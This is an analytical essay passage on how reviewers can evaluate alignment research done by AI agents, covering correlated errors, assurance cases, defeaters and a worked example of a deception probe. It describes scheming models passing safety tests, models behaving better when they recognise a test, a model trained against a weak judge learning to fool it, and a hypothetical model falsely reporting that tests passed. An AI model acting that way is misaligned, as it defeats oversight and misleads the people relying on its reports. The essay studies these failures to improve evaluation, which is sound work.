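Somebody noticed all of the faults described so far. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about the ones that nobody notices. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, and each generation of agents helps to decide whether the next is safe. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of evidence into an estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is trying to sabotage it. (In a discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one participant agreed that current systems are very unlikely to be scheming.)

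The argument depends on which fuzzy tasks people can supervise. It is hard to define what makes something look like a bus, but people reliably recognise one in a photograph, so they can mark an AI system's answers. A task is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed. In the nineteenth century, for example, physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. If people train an AI system on judgements like these, it will learn the mistakes in them.

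Alignment researchers face two tasks of this kind. One is judging what a test on a stand-in implies for the real system, and a mistake there makes a single paper's conclusion false. The other is combining results across papers, which can go wrong even if the uncertainty stated in each paper is correct.

As an example of the second problem, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming. All ten assume the theory that an AI assistant's behaviour is best explained as that of a character the model has learned to play.

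To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a harmless system would pass the tests in all ten papers, and that each test has a 20% chance of passing a scheming system by mistake. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that a scheming system passes all ten tests is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming system passes every test. If the theory is true, the system passes each test one time in nine. Each paper is as reliable as before, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. But the chance that a scheming system passes all ten tests is now about 10%, which is only half the 20% chance that it passes a single test.

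If we initially gave the system a 20% chance of scheming, ten independent passes would lower this to about one in 40 million. If the passes all rely on the shared theory, they lower it only to about 2.4%. A reviewer who checked the papers one at a time would find them equally good in both cases. The error is the unstated assumption that the papers are independent, which no individual paper needs to make.

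Looking for papers that share an obvious assumption would not always reveal which papers are likely to be wrong together. Suppose papers A and B are each wrong half the time, independently, and paper C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong. Errors in any two of the papers are then independent, but the chance that all three are wrong is 1/4 instead of 1/8. The correlations between errors can also change. If a new system learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

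### Five reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers could make all of these mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think that reviewers will find them harder to spot in research by AI. The first is optimisation pressure. Training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't.

Selection by reviewers has a similar effect. To use invented numbers again, suppose a batch of papers contains 80 step errors and 20 flaws outside the steps, and reviewers catch 90% of the step errors but only 10% of the other flaws.

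| | Step errors | Flaws outside the steps | Share outside the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| After one review | 8 | 18 | 69% |
| After a second review | 0.8 | 16.2 | 95% |

Suppose developers then train the agent on the first review, and this removes only the errors that the reviewers caught. Its next batch has 8 step errors and 18 other flaws. The reviewers find 7.2 + 1.8 = 9 faults, compared with 74 in the first batch. The number of faults they find has fallen by almost 90%, although the number of flaws outside the steps has fallen by only 10%.

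The example assumes that reviewers catch the two kinds of error at different rates. If they caught 90% of both, flaws outside the steps would still be 20% of what remained. Kirgis and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did not measure these rates. The total number of errors also falls in the example, from 100 to 26, so hard-to-spot errors can make up a larger share without becoming more numerous. To conclude that training makes matters worse, we would also need to assume that it creates new hidden errors, or that people trust the work too much once they find fewer faults in it.

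Some evidence supports the first of these assumptions. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, a model trained against a weaker judge learned to fool it. The jailbreak methods that made models refuse harmless requests exploited a similar weakness in a benchmark. Neither result involved human reviewers of alignment research. AI reviewers might have the same trouble, since an untrained judge gave very high scores to some worthless model-written critiques.

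The second reason is that AI systems may make mistakes unlike those of people. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. Kirgis and colleagues observed some strange behaviour. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. But unfamiliar mistakes may be easier to notice. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called its experiments "bizarre", which suggests that he noticed their problems.

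Errors in research produced by AI may also be more correlated, because many agents share the same parameters and training data. Chen and colleagues found that agents working on one problem tended to converge on one approach. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In an experiment on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made their methods more varied at first, but this effect disappeared within about 20 methods. The 1,601 methods are therefore not independent attempts. We don't know whether people would have varied more. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent's method relied on the same basic mechanism, so reading the same literature may matter as much as sharing parameters.

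The fourth reason is volume. A larger collection of papers has more connections for an assessor to miss, and reviewers under pressure may read each paper less carefully. The study by Chen and colleagues already included too many methods for a person to inspect by rerunning them. They required the agents to write a short paper about each method before training, and used another model to check that the paper matched the code. This makes the work easier to follow, but a person still has to read the papers, and the check can only find mismatches between the paper and the code. It can't show that the code measures the right thing.

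Finally, solutions for systems far more capable than people might rely on concepts that no human reviewer can follow. This is still a prediction. Kirgis and colleagues found the first versions of the two rejected papers so hard to read that they asked for a rewrite, but the cause was bad writing rather than ideas beyond human understanding.

### What experiments can correct

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research contains undetected errors too. Omohundro's mistake about completeness, which did not involve AI, lasted about 15 years. Human review is also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues describe tests in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

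No study has yet fairly compared the errors of AI systems with those of people. The reviewers of the two rejected papers had spent months on the questions, while the agents had six days. In the study of ten alignment failures, only the agents could revise their methods. Neither study shows that AI errors are harder to spot than human ones.

Researchers also rely on experiments, which can expose errors that everyone missed. The agent that wrote the personality paper first claimed that changing a model's parameters worked better than a rival method, but the advantage disappeared when the agent gave the rival the same training budget. The detector agent thought at one point that a second model had reversed its main finding, then checked the statistics and found a mistake. In the study by Chen and colleagues, separate benchmarks exposed methods that worked on only one test.

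Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated testing usually corrects errors in science, but they argue that alignment lacks a safe way to do this for the final, overall safety assessment. If that assessment is too optimistic, a company may release a misaligned system before anyone discovers the mistake, and the harm could be catastrophic.

This reply is strong for the assessment as a whole but weaker for much of the research behind it. Deception and sycophancy already occur in small models, so researchers can test a remedy without putting anyone at risk and discard it if it fails on a new benchmark. They can't safely test whether the remedy will still work on a more capable system that behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. They have to infer this from less capable systems, and a mistake in that inference may not show up in any experiment they can safely run.

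## How to review alignment research without a known right answer

Suppose an AI agent studies a chat model that a company has released and submits a short report about a probe. A probe is a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a network computes while producing an answer. The agent, model and figures are invented.

1. We trained a probe to separate the model's deceptive answers from its honest ones.
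2. On 1,000 new test answers, half of them deceptive, the probe classified 990 correctly.
3. So the probe detects deception with 99% accuracy.
4. Among 10,000 answers that the model gave to real users, the probe flagged 100. We would expect that many false alarms if every answer were honest.
5. So the deployed model is honest.

In an appendix, the agent explains that it obtained the deceptive answers by telling the model to lie.

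A reviewer who does a step check finds no errors in the files. The probe had not seen the test answers, and it wrongly flagged 5 of the 500 honest ones and missed 5 of the 500 deceptive ones, so the 99% accuracy figure is correct. Line 4 is also a better argument than it may look. If 2% of 10,000 answers to users had been lies and the probe had caught 99% of them, it would have flagged 198 lies and 98 honest answers, or 296 in all.

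A strict checker could still object to the word "so" in line 5, but that wouldn't tell the agent what is missing. A second AI could cross-examine the agent, and models can check the agent's answers for consistency or rate objections someone else has raised. A reviewer can use the procedures below to come up with the objections.

### Borderline cases

A reviewer can start with the word that matters most to the conclusion, here "deceptive", and list cases where people might hesitate to use it.

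| Answer from the model | Among the agent's deceptive examples? | Would it make the model dishonest? |
|---|---|---|
| A lie that a tester ordered | Yes | Hardly, since the tester asked for it |
| A claim to have run a check that it skipped | No | Yes |
| True statements chosen to mislead | No | Yes |
| Agreement with a false belief, to please the user | No | Yes |
| A liar's lines in a story | No | No |

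The agent's only examples of deception are lies told on instruction, which are about the least worrying kind. The word "deception" therefore changes meaning between line 3 and the conclusion, perhaps without the agent noticing.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) improve an engineering safety argument that relies on the claim that a system "passed N tests". They ask whether an unreliable system could also fit this description. It could, because almost any system eventually passes N tests if we ignore its failures along the way. They replace the claim with one about N successive successes and no other failures.

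This procedure can expose bad definitions, equivocation and some unstated assumptions. Different readings of the same text caused many of the large initial disagreements among the experts who rated critiques for LMCA, which is some reason to settle definitions early. But the reviewer has to think of the right cases, and people may disagree about them. The agent could also narrow line 5 to "the deployed model rarely gives answers that resemble lies told to order". That would be more accurate, but the company would still not know whether its model is honest.

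### Assumptions and defeaters

Engineers have a more systematic way to list what an argument takes for granted. In an assurance case, they set out a claim about a system, the smaller claims that support it, and the evidence for each. When the claim is about safety, they usually call it a safety case. Railway developers have written safety cases for many years.

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step in an assurance case to be deductive wherever possible. If the smaller claims don't guarantee the larger one, the author adds a "side claim" that closes the gap and needs its own evidence. If the author can't yet say what would close it, a placeholder meaning "something missing here" stays in the diagram as a reminder. For line 5 of the probe report, a reviewer might ask for these side claims:

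- The probe catches lies that nobody ordered as reliably as lies that a tester ordered.
- The 10,000 answers include enough situations in which the model might lie.
- The model does not mislead users with true statements.
- The company has not changed the model since the agent tested it.

The reviewer then asks how well the evidence separates the claim from its opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, which decides whether a test result is correct. Its developers validated it thoroughly on the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed a little. The validation gives no information about the changed requirements, so Bloomfield and Rushby give it no weight without more evidence.

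One measure of weight that they discuss, due to John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, compares the probability of the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Let e be the observation that the probe flagged 120 answers or fewer. If the model is honest, the probability of e is about 0.98. If the model lies in 2% of its answers and the probe catches such lies, the probability is almost zero and the measure is 1. If the probe treats such lies like honest answers, the probability is again 0.98 and the measure is 0. A reviewer who thinks these two possibilities are equally likely would use the average probability, 0.49, which gives (0.98 − 0.49) / (0.98 + 0.49), or about 0.33. So the weight of line 4 depends almost entirely on the first side claim, which the agent never made. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against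 putting numbers on such judgements, since asking the question informally already provides much of the benefit.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt an assurance case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a log in which the deployed model lied to a customer. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the agent having mislabelled some test answers. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference from the evidence to the claim. The best one here is that the probe may respond to the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself, and no real user gives that instruction.

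Side claims can expose unstated assumptions, and a search for defeaters can also turn up false premises, bad analogies and omissions. But the search may miss some defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby ask authors to justify the claim that they have found all the relevant doubts. In one of their own examples they can't justify it, so they add an entry called "other doubts". This is honest, but a reviewer still faces the problem Wentworth raised, that nobody can easily verify that nothing is missing.

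There is more evidence that safety cases contain errors than that these techniques remove them. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases and found a significant number of fallacies. People who write a safety case are trying to show that their system is safe, and Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce one free of confirmation bias.

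Even the defeaters that people find may not help the next reviewer. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) surveyed 46 papers for *Defeater Cards* and concluded that engineers handle defeaters in an ad hoc way and describe them inconsistently. They warn that poor records could let a developer game an audit and project false confidence. They propose a standard card for each defeater that records who raised it, why it matters, which version of the system it concerns and when someone should review it again. For the probe report, a reviewer might record on a card that the result no longer applies once the company retrains the model. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards in two case studies but have not yet tested them with users.

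Adding up the remaining doubt is harder still. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Bloomfield and Rushby's method to part of an argument that an AI system can't help with cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but to be 95% confident in its overall claim, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each one (0.993⁷ is about 0.95). They doubt that anyone could be that confident about uncertain future events. If the four side claims in the probe report were independent, a reviewer who was 90% sure of each would be only about 66% sure of all four (0.9⁴).

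Barrett and colleagues point out that an argument with several separate lines of support might do better. They also recommend that people outside the company look for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Language models might help find defeaters, and *CoDefeater* (2024) describes two case studies of this.

### Rebuilding the argument

A reviewer who has read the probe report will tend to think about probes. To avoid this, a company could give a second team the model and the question "Does this model deceive its users?", but not the report. Instead of building a probe, that team might check the model's claims about its actions against the logs. Comparing the two arguments would then reveal a framing fault, because the agent had tested whether the probe fires when the company needed to know whether users can rely on the model's statements.

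Bloomfield and Rushby propose something similar, called a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the main claim is false. This is easier than arguing that the claim is true, because one strong defeater is enough. But they also see that a fully independent team may structure its argument so differently that many of its objections are irrelevant to the original. In 2020 they still listed the usefulness of countercases as something to evaluate.

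The human reviewers of the two rejected papers by AI agents had already written papers on the same questions, so in effect they had built their own arguments first. This may have helped them notice faults such as the missing comparison, but nobody compared these reviewers with others who hadn't done so.

The same study also shows how rebuilding can fail. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated many of Claude Opus 4.8's mistakes, even though the two models come from different companies. Agreement between two AI systems is therefore weak evidence that either is right. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but a reviewer still has to compare their premises to find the error. Rebuilding can also take as much work as the original research.

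### Attacking the conclusion

Reviewers can also ignore the agent's reasoning and try to show that the deployed model is dishonest. They don't know whether it is honest in general, but they can create situations in which they know the truth. For instance, they could give the model 100 programming tasks, disable its testing tool so that it gets an error message whenever it tries to run its tests, and then ask it whether the tests passed.

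Suppose the model says yes in 30 cases. Line 5 is false, or at least needs a very forgiving definition of "honest". The reviewers can establish this without reading lines 1 to 4, but they don't yet know which of those lines is to blame. They can find out more by running the probe on the 30 false answers:

- If it flags 29 or 30, it can detect lies that nobody ordered. The fault is more likely in line 4, because the 10,000 answers may have included few situations like this one.
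- If it flags none, the probe's success on ordered lies did not carry over, and line 3 is too broad.

Lakatos's pupils used the picture frame similarly, to find the part of the proof that needed work. The second result would still leave open how to define deception. The model might have written "all tests passed" out of habit, with nothing happening inside it that the probe should count as deception, but a user who relied on the answer would be misled either way.

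The test is more informative if the agent predicts the result beforehand. If line 3 means what it seems to mean, the agent should expect the probe to flag nearly all the false answers. An agent that makes no prediction can more easily explain afterwards why these lies were a special case.

Testing an argument's conclusion can reveal a fault anywhere in the argument, including an omission that nobody has noticed, because reviewers compare the conclusion with what actually happens instead of with the text. But passing a test proves much less than failing one. A model that lies in 1% of tasks would still have about a 5% chance of answering honestly in all 300 tasks of a test (0.99³⁰⁰). A model may also behave better than usual if it recognises the test. And if the conclusion is about a system that doesn't exist yet or is too dangerous to test, reviewers have to test a weaker system and argue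 that the result carries over.

### Testing the reviewers

We could choose better between these procedures if we knew how often reviewers using each one find real faults. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, propose several ways that future research could measure this, but there are no results yet.

One is to use tasks that experts can judge easily and other people can't. A researcher who has built many probes might see at once that this one could be responding to the instruction to lie. We could give the probe report to people without that experience, have half of them list defeaters, and count how many in each group reach the expert's verdict. The expert then supplies the ground truth. This would show whether a procedure helps people catch up with experts, but not whether it catches errors that the experts share. (When nearly all physicists believed in the aether, an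 expert's verdict would have been the wrong answer key.)

Another option is to use research finished after a model's training data ends, so that the model can't remember the outcome. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent a project's notes, meeting records and code, and comparing how well it and human researchers continue the work. They also suggest having non-experts solve finished problems with the help of agents, to see which kinds of team and review get the right result most often. The study with the two rejected papers did something similar with unpublished research, but it mainly tested the agents as researchers. Finished projects with a clear outcome may also be easier to judge than the disputes reviewers most need help with.

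The last proposal is to plant errors. One team prompts an agent to hide mistakes in a collection of papers, and another tries to find them with AI assistance. The researchers then record what kinds of mistakes the second team misses and how serious they are. Carlsmith suggests a version for philosophy, in which researchers write subtly bad arguments, find people who can't spot the flaws, and test whether AI assistance helps.

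We can easily plant an omission by deleting a paragraph from a good paper. We could also plant equal numbers of errors in an argument's steps and flaws outside them, then measure how often reviewers catch each kind. The test set should include sound papers too, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

Planted errors could help us estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose researchers plant 20 errors, and reviewers find 12 of them along with 9 that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the reviewers caught 60% of each, so there were about 15 real errors and 6 are left. But the real errors have already survived the agent's training and its own checks, so they may be harder to find, and the planted errors don't show how much harder. If the reviewers caught only 30% of the real errors, there were about 30 and 21 are left.

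### Carlsmith's strategy

So far, the reviewers have mostly examined the research itself. Carlsmith calls this output-focused evaluation and contrasts it with process-focused evaluation, which examines whoever or whatever produced the research. People usually combine the two. In his example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

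A reviewer who can't tell whether the probe report is right could therefore ask how reliable the agent has been on questions where people could check its answers. Carlsmith's version uses problems of increasing difficulty. If people can mark physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success gives them some reason to trust it on level 3. He notes that this doesn't work if the system is scheming, because it could do well on the problems people can check in order to mislead them about the rest.

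His strategy for automating alignment research builds on this distinction:

1. Use AI systems first for alignment research that experiments can check.
2. Have them run large numbers of experiments on ways to evaluate research, such as debate, studies of how AI behaviour carries over to new situations, and tools for examining a network's internals.
3. Use the improved methods to evaluate AI systems that do conceptual research.

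Carlsmith puts experimental work first because people have a better record of evaluating it than of evaluating philosophy. He is cautiously optimistic that we can build AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without any major conceptual advance that experiments can't check. But he doesn't claim that better evaluation methods will certainly be good enough. For example, he doubts that a large group of average online workers could evaluate new string theory research, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI systems debate it.

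He also quotes Yudkowsky, who observed that he and Christiano had argued about alignment for years, that both were honest, and that other people still couldn't tell who was right. Judging similar arguments from an AI system, which might not be honest, could be harder.

### What does the experiment measure?

One objection to starting with experiments is that deciding what each experiment shows is itself a conceptual judgment. The probe report's main fault, for example, is that the agent measured lies told on instruction and drew a conclusion about honesty. The report has this fault even though it seems to belong to the kind of research that is easiest to check, since it has a clear numerical score and anyone can repeat the measurement.

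Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about research that looks routine. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret the model's responses. They also warn against assuming that an agent trained to predict the results of honesty tests will learn to design good ones. If the tests don't measure honesty, getting better at predicting their results may not help the agent design tests that do.

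Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He responds to the question of single experiments much as he responded to Wentworth, by saying that competing interpretations often lead to different predictions. Interpretations of the probe can be tested this way. A reviewer could tell the model to lie about geography and then ask it about chemistry. The chemistry answers should be honest, but the instruction to lie is still in the conversation, so if the probe flags those answers, it is responding to the instruction.

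This seems a good reply to any doubt that someone has stated and can safely test. It helps much less with whether the probe will still work on a more capable model that knows about probes, which reviewers can only infer from weaker models.

Evaluating the process behind a piece of research can also be circular. Carlsmith mentions probes for detecting deception among the possible tools for this. If a company trusts the agent's work because a probe finds no deception in the agent, it relies on the same kind of inference that the agent made about the chat model. Even a perfect probe would not show that the report is correct, because the agent may be sincerely mistaken.
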